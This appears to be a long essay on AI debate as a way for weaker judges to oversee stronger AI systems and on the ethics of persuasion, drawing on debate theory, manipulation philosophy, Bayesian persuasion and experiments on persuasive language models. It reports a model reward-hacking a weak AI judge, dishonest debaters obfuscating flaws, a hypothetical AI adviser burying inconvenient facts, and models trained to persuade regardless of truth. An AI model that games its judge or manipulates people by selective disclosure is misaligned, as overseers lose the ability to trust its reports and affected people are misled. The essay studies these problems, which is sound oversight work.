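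The judge does not need to read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), if a circuit of a million elementary logical operations can compute the answer to a question, a judge can decide a suitably built debate about that question by inspecting about 23 bits of the transcript.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

The original result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit with what researchers call an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which Alice claims that a very long number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains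 a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. But to win, he must pick a range that contains a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one on an ordinary computer. If he guesses wrong, the debate continues about a range in which Alice's claim is true.

Both debaters then know there is a flaw, but neither can show it to the judge. Something similar happened unplanned in earlier experiments. This would be worse for the baker than an ordinary lie, because hiring an honest second adviser would not protect him from it.

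Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that Bob state how probable each of Alice's sub-claims is, instead of looking for the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and gains points only if she correctly says whether his probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of her ten sub-claims is false and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if she obfuscates again in the next round, it will be off by about one percentage point. Her points are proportional to his error, so she gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do his part, on average, with computing effort comparable to Alice's.

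The drawback is that an honest Alice can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when its parts become slightly less certain. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. Suppose Alice claims that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. A proof in which all 500 steps must hold has a ρ of 500, and a 0.2 per cent chance of error in each step could, in the worst case, make it certain that one of them is wrong. If every argument for a true claim is this unstable, Alice will lose even though she is honest and the claim is true.

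An earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, which shows how easily specialists can miss a bad step. Three researchers, who are now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtained a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. Bob either shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her sub-claims for further debate. Suppose she says that two thirds of the published papers support her, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts on then do not support her, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, he would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching her, so he objects instead that her conclusion is too sensitive.

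If each paper's claim rests on 99 others, and so on for three levels, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is then at least 1 in 64, and his chance of catching it at least once in 300 repetitions is more than 99 per cent. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better on such problems if they use human judgement only as a source of answers and assume nothing about how people reach them.

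The baker should therefore ask the adviser for a case that would still hold if a few of its parts turned out to be wrong. If the barrier makes sense only under the rainfall assumption on page six, he has a good reason to vote no, even if neither he nor a rival adviser can find anything wrong with that assumption.

### Experiments with weaker judges

The theory assumes a judge who can reliably settle the simple questions at the end of a debate, but experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge actual debates well. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, had AI language models read science-fiction stories and argue for different answers to questions about them. The judges, some human and some AI, saw two possible answers and three rounds of argument but not the story. Software marked which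 quotations really came from the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each of the 507 participants judged one case, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. The debaters had no story to quote from. The table gives the percentage of right answers in both studies, where judges chose between two answers.

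| Questions and judges | Speakers | Without hearing them | After hearing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judges | One adviser | 60 | 78 |
| Stories, human judges | Two debaters | 60 | 88 |
| Stories, AI judges | One adviser | 48 | 54 |
| Stories, AI judges | Two debaters | 48 | 76 |
| Science, human judges | One adviser | 51 | 49 |
| Science, human judges | Two debaters | 41 | 58 |

In both studies, two opposed speakers helped people more than one did. But as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, the story experiment tested a gap in information, not reasoning. A good quotation could close that gap. The science experiment came closer to the town's situation, and people were still wrong about 42 per cent of the time after the debate. When judges voted as a group and confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent. Discussing the debate with one another for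 a few minutes did not improve people's answers.

In the story experiment, software chose the most persuasive of several drafts for each argument, much as the adviser did with her thousand. As it selected harder for persuasiveness, AI judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with two debaters. Choosing drafts for how well they win agreement therefore seems less dangerous when an opponent can do the same. Human judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript, so being able to ask questions may help the baker less than hearing a capable opponent.

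A single speaker's persuasiveness can depend even less on truth than the table suggests. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems persuaded unsure listeners of truths and falsehoods equally well. The systems were relatively less persuasive with falsehoods when listeners were already confident of the truth, but listeners seldom started out confident, and nearly half of their confident answers were wrong. Truth also gave AI speakers a smaller advantage than it gave human speakers, possibly because the AI speakers were more persuasive in general. If so, the bus driver is safest with an adviser who is not too persuasive.

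The results are less encouraging when a weaker AI system replaces the human judge. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the judge accepted more answers even as fewer were right. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge remained about as accurate as before, and the model's best score was about 75 per cent instead of 73. But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge overrated. A limit of 150 words prevented this, but it also kept critics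 from explaining themselves fully.

A second speaker therefore helps only under certain conditions. Kenton and colleagues cite a finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate with untrained debaters helps only if the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how Engels and colleagues compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability between the two systems, debate had the highest success rate, but success in all four games declined as the stronger system improved. No experiment described here involved speakers who outclass people as thoroughly as the adviser outclasses the town.

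### Claims about what is right

These experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could count the judges' mistakes. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which studied judges with strong and conflicting beliefs, used 121 factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Nobody has a verified answer to whether the town may put its floodwater on the farms. Irving and colleagues admitted that it is easy to doubt whether debate works for complex moral questions, since people may refuse to give up mistaken moral sentiments in response to arguments. They suggested starting with questions that people tend to answer in a biased way on their own, and measuring whether two or three rounds of debate reduce the bias.

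Habermas's account of norms raises a deeper difficulty, because it makes a norm's validity depend partly on agreement. The librarian's test works because whether the two drainage networks differ doesn't depend on what she thinks, but with a norm the adviser has no such independent fact to get right. A test could still show that the adviser predicts agreement well. For example, she could seal her forecasts of how each resident would answer after a month of discussion, and the librarian could open them at the end. But if the town then used her forecast instead of holding its next discussion, the residents would not have reached the agreement on which the norm's validity partly depends.

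The formal models of debate also assume that human judgement gives one correct answer to each simple question at the end. This is reasonable if the question is whether a number is prime. But if the question is whether it is fair to flood a field for a few thousand euros, the baker and a farmer may both understand it perfectly and still disagree. The debate's outcome then depends on which of them judges it. (D) refers to everyone affected, so neither can settle the question for the other.

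Testing and trust can still help with most of what the residents need to know. How deep the water would stand on the farms, how often, and what it would cost to move the cattle are factual questions. Two advisers could debate them, and the one arguing against the barrier would have good reason to mention the fields that were hidden in a sentence about insurance in draft 733. The residents would then have to decide whether the farmers should bear this to keep the shops dry. Many of the arguments on that question are short, such as that the farmers were there first or that the town could pay them properly, and the baker can judge these as well as anyone.

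Some moral arguments are long. The adviser might have a 500-step argument that the arrangement is fair to people not yet born, and the residents might be unable to follow it. Even if they checked the facts in it, tested her on some of them and trusted her about the rest, they would have no reason of their own to think the arrangement fair. That would be acceptable for a claim about the river, because a well-supported belief can rest on evidence about the speaker, but Habermas's account requires people to accept a norm for reasons they share. Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for claims about what is right than for claims about what is true, and the adviser would do better to look for a shorter argument than to ask for more trust.

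## How true statements and valid arguments can manipulate

Suppose the adviser finds a shorter argument with six steps. Every statement in it is true, and the baker checks each step before he votes yes. If she chose it to keep him from thinking about the farms, she acted strategically by Habermas's definitions. But those definitions don't explain how she could have manipulated a man who reasoned correctly from true premises, or how much his agreement is worth if she did.

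### Whether manipulation has to impair reasoning

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulators do not always bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities. He takes the opposite view to be dominant, and many philosophers think that good reasons cannot manipulate anyone. The rational capacities are those to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's own values, and act on the result. A scientist who controlled a man's choices by stimulating his brain would bypass them. A man who wants to avoid the theatre subverts them if he mentions the stove to a companion who compulsively checks it, so that she turns back and they miss the play.

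The dominant view can also explain how some true statements manipulate. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor doesn't want to give a scarce treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who demands every chance of a longer life. Ninety per cent of patients survive the treatment. He tells her that ten per cent do not, and she refuses it. The two figures contain the same information, so if she would have accepted the treatment on hearing that ninety per cent survive, she is making a mistake, and the doctor is exploiting it.

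Gorin's counterexamples involve no such mistake. In one, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he gives her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along, even though she had reasoned well and had good grounds for what she believed.

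This case should worry the bus driver, who planned to judge the adviser by a year of weekly river forecasts. An adviser who meant to deceive the town about the barrier would prepare those forecasts as carefully as an honest one would. Her record would therefore be weak evidence of her honesty, especially if she had a lot to gain from a single lie at the end of the year.

In another counterexample, a candidate for president cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she adopts the most popular policies on other issues, argues for them persuasively and wins. Then she aggressively cuts emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons to support them.

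A defender of the dominant view could reply that the voters were missing a relevant fact, since they didn't know what she meant to do first. The woman in the other story was missing one too. Neither the voters nor the woman reasoned badly, but they misunderstood what the speaker was doing. These cases show that a manipulator can offer only good reasons, but they leave open whether she could do so without hiding anything.

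### Reasons chosen for their effect

In a working draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin proposes his own theory that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. He starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and judge them by how well they work. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that a manipulator will use a good reason if it is the most effective lever available.

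A manipulator differs from an honest speaker in how she would behave if the reason she gave were bad. An honest speaker who realizes, while trying to persuade a friend, that her argument is unsound will normally stop, even if the friend is nodding along. A manipulator has no such motive to stop, so it is a matter of luck if the person she influences ends up doing what he has good reason to do.

Gorin distinguishes three kinds of manipulation:

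- The manipulator does not believe that the other person has good reason to do what she wants.
- She believes that he has good reason, but that is not why she wants him to do it.
- She wants him to do it because he has good reason to, but she chooses her means only because they work.

The man who plans the lie is an example of the second kind. Gorin calls the third kind paternalistic. The adviser is an example of it if she sincerely thinks the barrier is good for the baker and sends him draft 733, which hides the mention of the farms in a sentence about insurance.

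A manipulator may need to hide very little. In one of Gorin's cases, a medical researcher wants terminally ill patients to join a drug trial. He admits that the new drug often has serious side effects, and truthfully adds that in an earlier study it extended life for twice as long as the standard drug. He doesn't say that this means two months instead of one. Many patients would prefer one comfortable month to two bad ones, but checking his claim wouldn't reveal the problem, because the claim is true. Similarly, the adviser could write that the barrier will halve the cost of flood damage without saying whether that cost is ten thousand euros a year or a million.

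Gorin's theory puts too much weight on motives. The mathematics teacher might stop caring whether her pupils reason well, and show them the proof about odd numbers only because the school pays her. The soundness of the proof would then matter to her only as a means, as it does to the man who plans the lie. Yet she wouldn't be manipulating the girl in the front row. If the proof were unsound, a colleague or an inspector would complain and she would stop teaching it, so her lessons would track reasons even though she didn't care about them. An adviser with excellent motives may fail to track reasons, because after a career of building barriers she no longer notices when an argument for one is weak.

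The speaker's motives matter for deciding whether to blame her. But to decide how far he can rely on having been convinced, the baker needs to know whether she would have convinced him even if the barrier had been a bad idea.

### Leaving out what would mislead

A speaker can also argue sincerely and soundly while suppressing evidence. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes a discussion about abortion between Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, and Bob. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion from them, so she doesn't mention them.

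Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and that reasons support it.
3. She knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. She deliberately leaves it out, because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect that she will leave it out.

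Draft 733 fits this definition even though it mentions the farms. Breakey counts a remark in the fine print as suppression if the speaker put it there so that the listener would miss it. A speaker may still give the most space to the points she considers most important. She also has an excuse if time is short, or if she is writing for a large audience and can't address every reader's concern.

Both excuses become weaker as the speaker becomes more capable. An adviser who can write a separate explanation for every household and answer any question at any hour cannot claim she had no room for the baker's cousin.

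An omission counts as manipulation in this sense only if the listener doesn't expect it. Lawyers and salespeople therefore rarely manipulate anyone in this way, because people know they argue for one side. Jurors also know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them. The town could likewise hire the adviser openly as an advocate for the barrier and tell residents to look elsewhere for the case against it, which would make her ten pages more honest but less persuasive.

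Breakey gives three reasons why rational manipulation is wrong. First, the listener has not consented to it, and it would stop working if the speaker told him about it. Second, it treats the listener as someone whose judgement the speaker has to manage instead of someone who can weigh evidence. Third, it interferes with how he runs his own life. Breakey adds that even a person who demonstrably reasons better has no right to rule another person's thoughts and actions, because each person's reason is there to govern that person's own life. This argument does not weaken as the gap in reasoning ability grows.

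Anna could answer that Bob is better off with true beliefs. Suppose she argues for 100 claims, 90 of which are true. If she tells him everything relevant, he accepts 60 of the true claims and 2 of the false ones. If she leaves out whatever she thinks would mislead him, he accepts 85 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones. By suppressing information, she has given him 25 more true beliefs and 7 more false ones, which seems to leave him better off.

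But Bob used to reject 8 of the 10 claims that Anna was wrong about, and now he rejects only one. She has stopped him from objecting where she needed correcting. His true beliefs are also less secure, as Breakey points out, because he may meet the missing evidence later and not know how to answer it. He may then stop trusting Anna about everything else.

The bargain would look even better if Anna were right about 999 claims in 1,000, so the appeal to true beliefs favours suppression most when a speaker reasons far better than her listeners. Breakey allows that this appeal may succeed in rare and urgent cases with very high stakes, but in ordinary life we don't think good results justify overriding somebody's consent. He also warns that people overestimate their own rationality, so a speaker who thinks she is right 999 times in 1,000 may be overestimating her accuracy.

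Stephen John, a philosopher who writes about science communication, thinks that a climate scientist may give a policymaker a falsely precise estimate if an honest one would seem too complicated to act on, provided that the conclusion is well established. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, replies that an argument based on the dangers of climate change does not extend to topics where less is at stake. He adds that, on John's own analysis, suspicions of dishonesty help drive distrust of science. An adviser who hid her doubts about the rainfall assumption on page six would risk the same distrust if a resident found out.

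### Good reasons as a form of pressure

A speaker who leaves nothing out can still seem to do something wrong. McKenna recounts a case from the philosopher George Tsai, who argued in 2014 that rational persuasion can be paternalistic. Claire is deciding whether to study law or philosophy. Her father, Peter, thinks law is the better choice and bombards her with arguments for it. Tsai grants that it might be rational for her to accept them. But he objects that Peter gives them at the wrong time and with a father's influence, so she can't consider the reasons on her own before she has to consider his opinion of them. Even if she chooses well, she may feel that the choice was not fully hers.

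McKenna adds the case of Craig, a patient with a chronic illness whose doctor spends a long time explaining the benefits of a device. The doctor doesn't have the illness and can say little about the cost or inconvenience of living with the device. He also controls which treatments Craig can get. His arguments may be good, but McKenna thinks pressing them this way undermines Craig's autonomy.

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) disputes this conclusion. He argues that Tsai's examples of paternalism depend on factors outside rational persuasion itself. Persuasion aims to show the listener why the reasons support the claim, so a speaker who expects him to take her word that they do isn't persuading him. A speaker may still take an "authoritative air" if she tells the listener to stop arguing and think about what she has said. Galley criticizes this because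 she demands respect for her reasons without showing any for his.

Galley also points out that it can be disrespectful not to argue with someone. He imagines a professor who meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. The professor has a lecture on this subject in his bag, but he decides she couldn't follow it and says nothing. An adviser who assumed the baker couldn't understand the case for the barrier, and so didn't explain it, would insult him in the same way.

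Galley is right that fathers and prescriptions can be separated from arguments. Pressure that comes from the speaker's skill is harder to separate. The adviser's only hold over the baker is that she answers each of his objections within seconds, courteously and correctly, and has another reason ready before he has finished thinking about the last one. By reasoning well, she puts him under the kind of pressure that Claire felt. A considerate adviser would make her case and then leave him to think about it for a few weeks.

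Her knowledge of him creates a further difficulty. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, assumes that people hold on to many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends or thinking well of themselves, and that they also see these beliefs as evidence of their good judgement. Suppose a farmer insists that the river has not been rising higher than it used to, partly because his father bought the lowest fields in the valley. On Marshall's argument, the adviser has three options, and each is disrespectful unless something excuses it:

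- She can ignore the father and talk only about the river, which is insensitive.
- She can tell the farmer that he is defending his father instead of looking at the evidence, which is uncivil.
- She can start with a few warm words about how well his father chose the land in his day, so that the farmer relaxes and listens, which is manipulative because she is pulling a string he doesn't know she can see.

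Marshall thinks persuasion is often justified but may leave the speaker with something to apologize for. The farmer's informed consent could remove the problem, but she could hardly get it without mentioning his father.

McKenna takes a kinder view of speakers who adapt their message to the listener. He discusses the legal scholar Dan Kahan's advice to present climate change to conservatives as a business opportunity. McKenna thinks that a conservative who then takes the problem more seriously has changed their mind rationally, because the framing removed an obstacle to appreciating evidence that was already there. By the same reasoning, the farmer changes his mind rationally if the warm words about his father leave him free to look at the river records.

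McKenna and Marshall can both be right about the farmer's case because they are judging different people. The farmer may have responded well to the evidence, and the adviser may have shown him too little respect in getting him to look at it. McKenna draws this distinction himself and says that a rational change of mind never shows that the speaker was entitled to cause it.

He also warns against judging a change of mind by the content of the message. A text may contain excellent arguments that play no part in persuading a reader who would have accepted any text that agreed with his politics. People can also respond rationally without hearing an argument. When an employer automatically enrols new staff in a pension scheme, a worker who has reason to trust the employer can treat the enrolment as a recommendation, and it is rational for her to follow it by staying in. So even if the baker checked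 all six steps of the adviser's argument and found them valid, it doesn't follow that they convinced him.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

In all these cases, the listener doesn't know something about the speaker, or the speaker pressures him. In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described a case with neither feature. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge is perfectly rational, knows what he wants, and convicts only if the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. Before any investigation, she knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor may not lie or hide results, but he chooses which investigation to carry out.

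If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone, because 30 per cent is below her threshold. If he uses a test that reveals the truth every time, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. He can do better with a worse test. He chooses one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for three out of seven innocent defendants. For 100 defendants, the results are:

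| | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge knows how the test works, so she calculates that 30 of the 60 defendants it points to are guilty. That just meets her threshold, and she convicts. The prosecutor has obtained 60 convictions although only 30 defendants are guilty.

No other investigation could get him convictions of more than 60 per cent of defendants. A test may raise or lower the judge's estimate of a defendant's guilt, but her estimates must still average 30 per cent across all defendants, because that is the true proportion of guilty people. Suppose she convicts a fraction *c* of the defendants. She convicts only when her estimate is at least 0.5, so the convictions alone contribute at least 0.5*c* to the average. Therefore 0.5*c* ≤ 0.3, and *c* ≤ 0.6.

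Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, set out the general form of this model. A sender publicly commits to a rule that gives the probability of each message in each possible state of the world. A receiver who sees a message updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then does what she expects to be best for her. The sender chooses the rule that produces the spread of beliefs that serves him best, but the average of those beliefs must equal her prior belief. The best rule for him often discloses only part of the information.

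It is hard to say that the prosecutor has manipulated the judge. He has not impaired her reasoning, and his method doesn't meet Breakey's definition of manipulation because she knows about it. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so the investigation neither helps nor harms her. But it harms the 30 innocent people in prison, who took no part in the exchange between two people who understood each other perfectly. The farmers across the river could end up in the same position if the adviser designed a study of the barrier to suit the shopkeepers.

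The prosecutor is also more open than most speakers, because he announces his test in advance and reports every result. If he could run five tests and show the judge only the one he liked, she would have to guess what he had left out. If she trusted him instead, she would convict too many people by her own standard.

A second investigator can remove the prosecutor's advantage even if the prosecutor keeps his bargain. Suppose the defence may commission its own test after seeing the result of his. If his test leaves the judge 50 per cent sure of guilt, the defence can choose a test that lowers her estimate to 49 per cent in about 98 per cent of cases, so that she acquits, and raises it to certainty in the other 2 per cent. The prosecutor can protect a conviction only by leaving the judge no doubt, so his best choice is a test that reveals the truth. The judge then convicts the 30 guilty defendants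 and nobody else. As in a debate before a weaker judge, the opponent helps by changing what the stronger speaker has reason to say.

### What being convinced is worth

The baker can apply the judge's reasoning to himself. The adviser's pages have convinced him, and he can ask how likely she is to be right.

The answer depends on her truth-sensitivity. Let *t* be the chance that she convinces him of a claim if it is true, let *f* be the chance that she convinces him of it if it is false, and let *p* be how likely the claim was before she spoke. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is true once she has convinced him is

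> *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the claim was as likely to be true as false, the result depends only on the ratio of *t* to *f*. The formula also applies to the prosecutor's test, where *p* is 0.3, *t* is 1 and *f* is 3/7, which gives 50 per cent.

The table compares three speakers who each argue for many claims, half of them true. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows how often a listener would be right if he believed what the speaker convinced him of and rejected the rest.

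| Convinces him of true claims | Convinces him of false claims | Chance of truth once convinced | Listener right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 86 | 75 |
| 95 | 90 | 51 | 52.5 |
| 95 | 10 | 90 | 92.5 |

The speaker who convinces people 95 per cent of the time when her claim is true and 90 per cent of the time when it is false is by far the most persuasive of the three. But a listener she convinces learns almost nothing about whether the claim is true, since she would probably have convinced him even if it were false. He learns much more when he is convinced by the speaker who fails with four true claims out of ten.

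Persuasive power does no harm if it works only for true claims, as the speaker in the last row shows. But a speaker who already convinces people of 60 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones has more room to improve with the false ones. Her success rate with true claims cannot even double, while her rate with false claims could grow tenfold. Once she can convince people of 90 per cent of false claims, the fact that she has convinced someone of a claim can raise its probability from 50 per cent to at most about 53 per cent, even if she can convince people of every true claim.

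The baker may object that he believes in the barrier because he checked the six steps, not because the adviser convinced him. This is a good reply in some cases. The girl in the front row doesn't need statistics about her teacher, because hardly anyone could get an attentive pupil to accept an equally short proof that two odd numbers add up to an odd one. For short proofs, *f* is close to zero whoever is speaking. The baker's check protects him equally well against invalid steps, but not against six valid steps that the adviser picked from several hundred possible arguments because they would lead him away from the farms. If she could also have found six such steps for a bad barrier, his careful check gives him little evidence about whether this one is good.

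He might also argue that an honest adviser wouldn't defend a bad plan. That may be true, and it would change *p*. If nine out of ten plans she argues for are good, he can be 90 per cent confident in this one, even if she could have convinced him of anything. But that confidence comes entirely from her choice of what to argue for, and her ten pages add nothing to it. He is relying on her honesty as much as the bus driver is, though he thinks he is judging her reasons.

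Nobody knows *t* and *f* exactly, but residents could estimate them by writing down which of the adviser's claims about the river convinced them and counting how many turned out to be true. Neither this count nor her forecasts would help them decide what is fair to the farmers.

### Experiments on persuasive AI systems

Researchers can measure some of this in experiments with AI systems, because they can instruct a system to argue for anything. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual had less effect.

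Researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that language models made. The methods that made the models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to put more information into a conversation, and where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy.

This result is partly good news for anyone who hopes that reasons move people. Participants responded to what looked like evidence, and guessing at their personalities added less persuasive power than giving them more to consider. But they could not check dozens of claims during a conversation, so additional false claims seem to have persuaded them much as true ones would have. The experiments do not measure truth-sensitivity, because most political positions have no verified answer, but they give a reason to expect it to fall when developers train systems for persuasion alone.

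*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) uses Habermas's own theory but is less informative about reasons than that framework suggests. Dönmez and Falenska took posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and publicly reward replies that change their mind. They had three language models, all first released in 2023, reply to about 13,500 posts on social and political subjects. They then used software to look for nine "social dimensions", including sharing knowledge, expressing trust, offering support and stressing similarity, in the models' replies and in those of human users.

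Nearly every reply from the models expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective". Human replies that changed somebody's mind stood out from other human replies for conveying knowledge and similarity. Compared with these successful human replies, the models' replies were 47 per cent less likely to convey knowledge and 39 per cent less likely to convey similarity.

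Dönmez and Falenska then showed paid raters 100 of the posts, each with a reply from GPT-3.5 and a human reply that had changed the poster's mind. Three raters judged each pair, and in 83 per cent of cases the majority thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. But the posters never saw the model's replies, and Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that the raters could only speculate about what would persuade someone else. The study did not measure whether the model's replies changed anyone's beliefs.

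The raters' preference cannot show that the replies persuaded through their reasons. It hardly varied with whether the human reply relied on knowledge or trust. When raters agreed with only one of the two replies, they nearly always rated it more persuasive, so they may have been reporting their own opinions.

Dönmez and Falenska treat the nine dimensions as illocutionary intents, but this stretches Habermas's term. Their software can detect friendly wording, but not whether a speaker is acting communicatively. A model that tells nearly everyone it understands them, whatever they have written, is closer to a case in Gorin's draft, in which an employee sincerely compliments his boss on a brilliant reorganization but would have said the same if it had been a disaster.

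Some of the earlier studies that Dönmez and Falenska review come closer to separating the effect of reasons from the effect of how they are presented. Karinshak and colleagues found in 2023 that people often rated pro-vaccination messages from an AI system as more persuasive than messages from human authors, except when a label said that AI had written them. The label did not change the arguments, so readers must have been responding partly to the source. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. Since developers use such preferences to train their systems, they may be unintentionally rewarding persuasion that does not depend on reasons.

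The most encouraging study in their review is by Costello and colleagues, who had people discuss conspiracy theories they believed in with GPT-4 Turbo. The model gave evidence tailored to each person's version of the theory, and belief fell by 20 per cent. Because the model argued only against the theories, this does not establish a victory for the better argument. The study measured how well the model could defend the truth, but not how well it would have argued for the theories. The experiments mentioned earlier do compare the two sides, and in them AI systems persuaded unsure listeners of truths and falsehoods equally well. For those listeners *t* and *f* were about the same, so a claim with even odds of being true before they were convinced still had even odds afterwards.

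Cheng and You trained one language model, the sender, to move another, the receiver, towards a chosen position on a disputed claim. They rewarded the sender only for how far the receiver's final stance favoured that position, regardless of the truth. This training made a small model about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its skill carried over to receivers it had not trained against. Larger models without this training also disclosed information selectively in ways that fit Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory.

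Forty-five people read 149 of the experiment's conversations and judged that, on the whole, the receiver had updated its beliefs reasonably, but the experiment did not test whether the sender could change people's own beliefs. The study is therefore better evidence about what such training rewards than about how people would react to the models it produces. A developer who wanted the sender to be sensitive to truth would have to reward it for convincing the receiver of true claims and penalize it for convincing the receiver of false ones, which requires knowing which claims are true.

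None of these experiments tested whether people would stay convinced after hearing what the speaker had left out. The town could test this before the vote. Suppose the adviser's pages have convinced 200 residents. Somebody who has read her discarded drafts picks out the best objection that the final version omits or buries. Then 100 of those residents, chosen at random, read the objection in plain words, while the other 100 read a page of the same length that repeats what they already know. If about as many people change their minds in both groups, the missing objection made little difference. If 60 people in the first group turn against the barrier and only 5 in the second, much of the adviser's success depended on omitting or burying the objection.

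## Whether an AI system can be a partner in discourse

Suppose the council's adviser is a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluent answers. It writes the ten pages and replies to residents at any hour. Someone may object that the baker isn't having a discussion with anybody, because no one means the words he reads.

This objection is independent of the complaint that the machine reasons too well, though people often confuse the two. A chatbot that gets its sums wrong doesn't reason better than anyone, but if machines can't mean anything, it still can't make the baker a promise. A brilliant human hydrologist may reason far beyond his ability to check, but she can promise, apologize and feel ashamed of a mistake. The two problems also need different remedies, because a rival adviser protects the baker against a superior reasoner, but if language models aren't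 speakers, adding a second one doesn't give him a speaker to talk to.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) distinguishes communicative competence, the ability to produce sentences that people can interpret and use, from epistemic agency, which involves standing behind a claim and answering for it. He argues that when a person talks to a language model, only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable for the consequences, and an answer matters only if people take it up. In his view, greater ability doesn't change these conditions, though it makes them easier to forget.

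Fenoglio is right that greater ability does not turn a non-speaker into a speaker, but it also makes his first condition harder to fulfil. If the machine can't hold itself to a standard, the baker has to do it. He can't when the gap in ability is extreme, so nobody in the conversation is checking anything. The two objections are separate, but a machine is a worse partner in discourse if both apply than if only one does.

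### Monti's argument

Habermas never wrote systematically about generative AI. The philosopher Paolo Monti worked out what Habermas's theory implies about it in *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) and revised that account in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026).

Monti starts from a distinction, which Habermas adapted from the linguist Noam Chomsky, between performance (what people actually say) and competence (the know-how behind it). Communicative competence includes knowing what speakers take for granted when they address one another, such as that each could defend her claims. Monti grants that chatbots perform impressively but denies that they have communicative competence, except in a "structurally derivative" form that depends on claims people made in the texts used for training.

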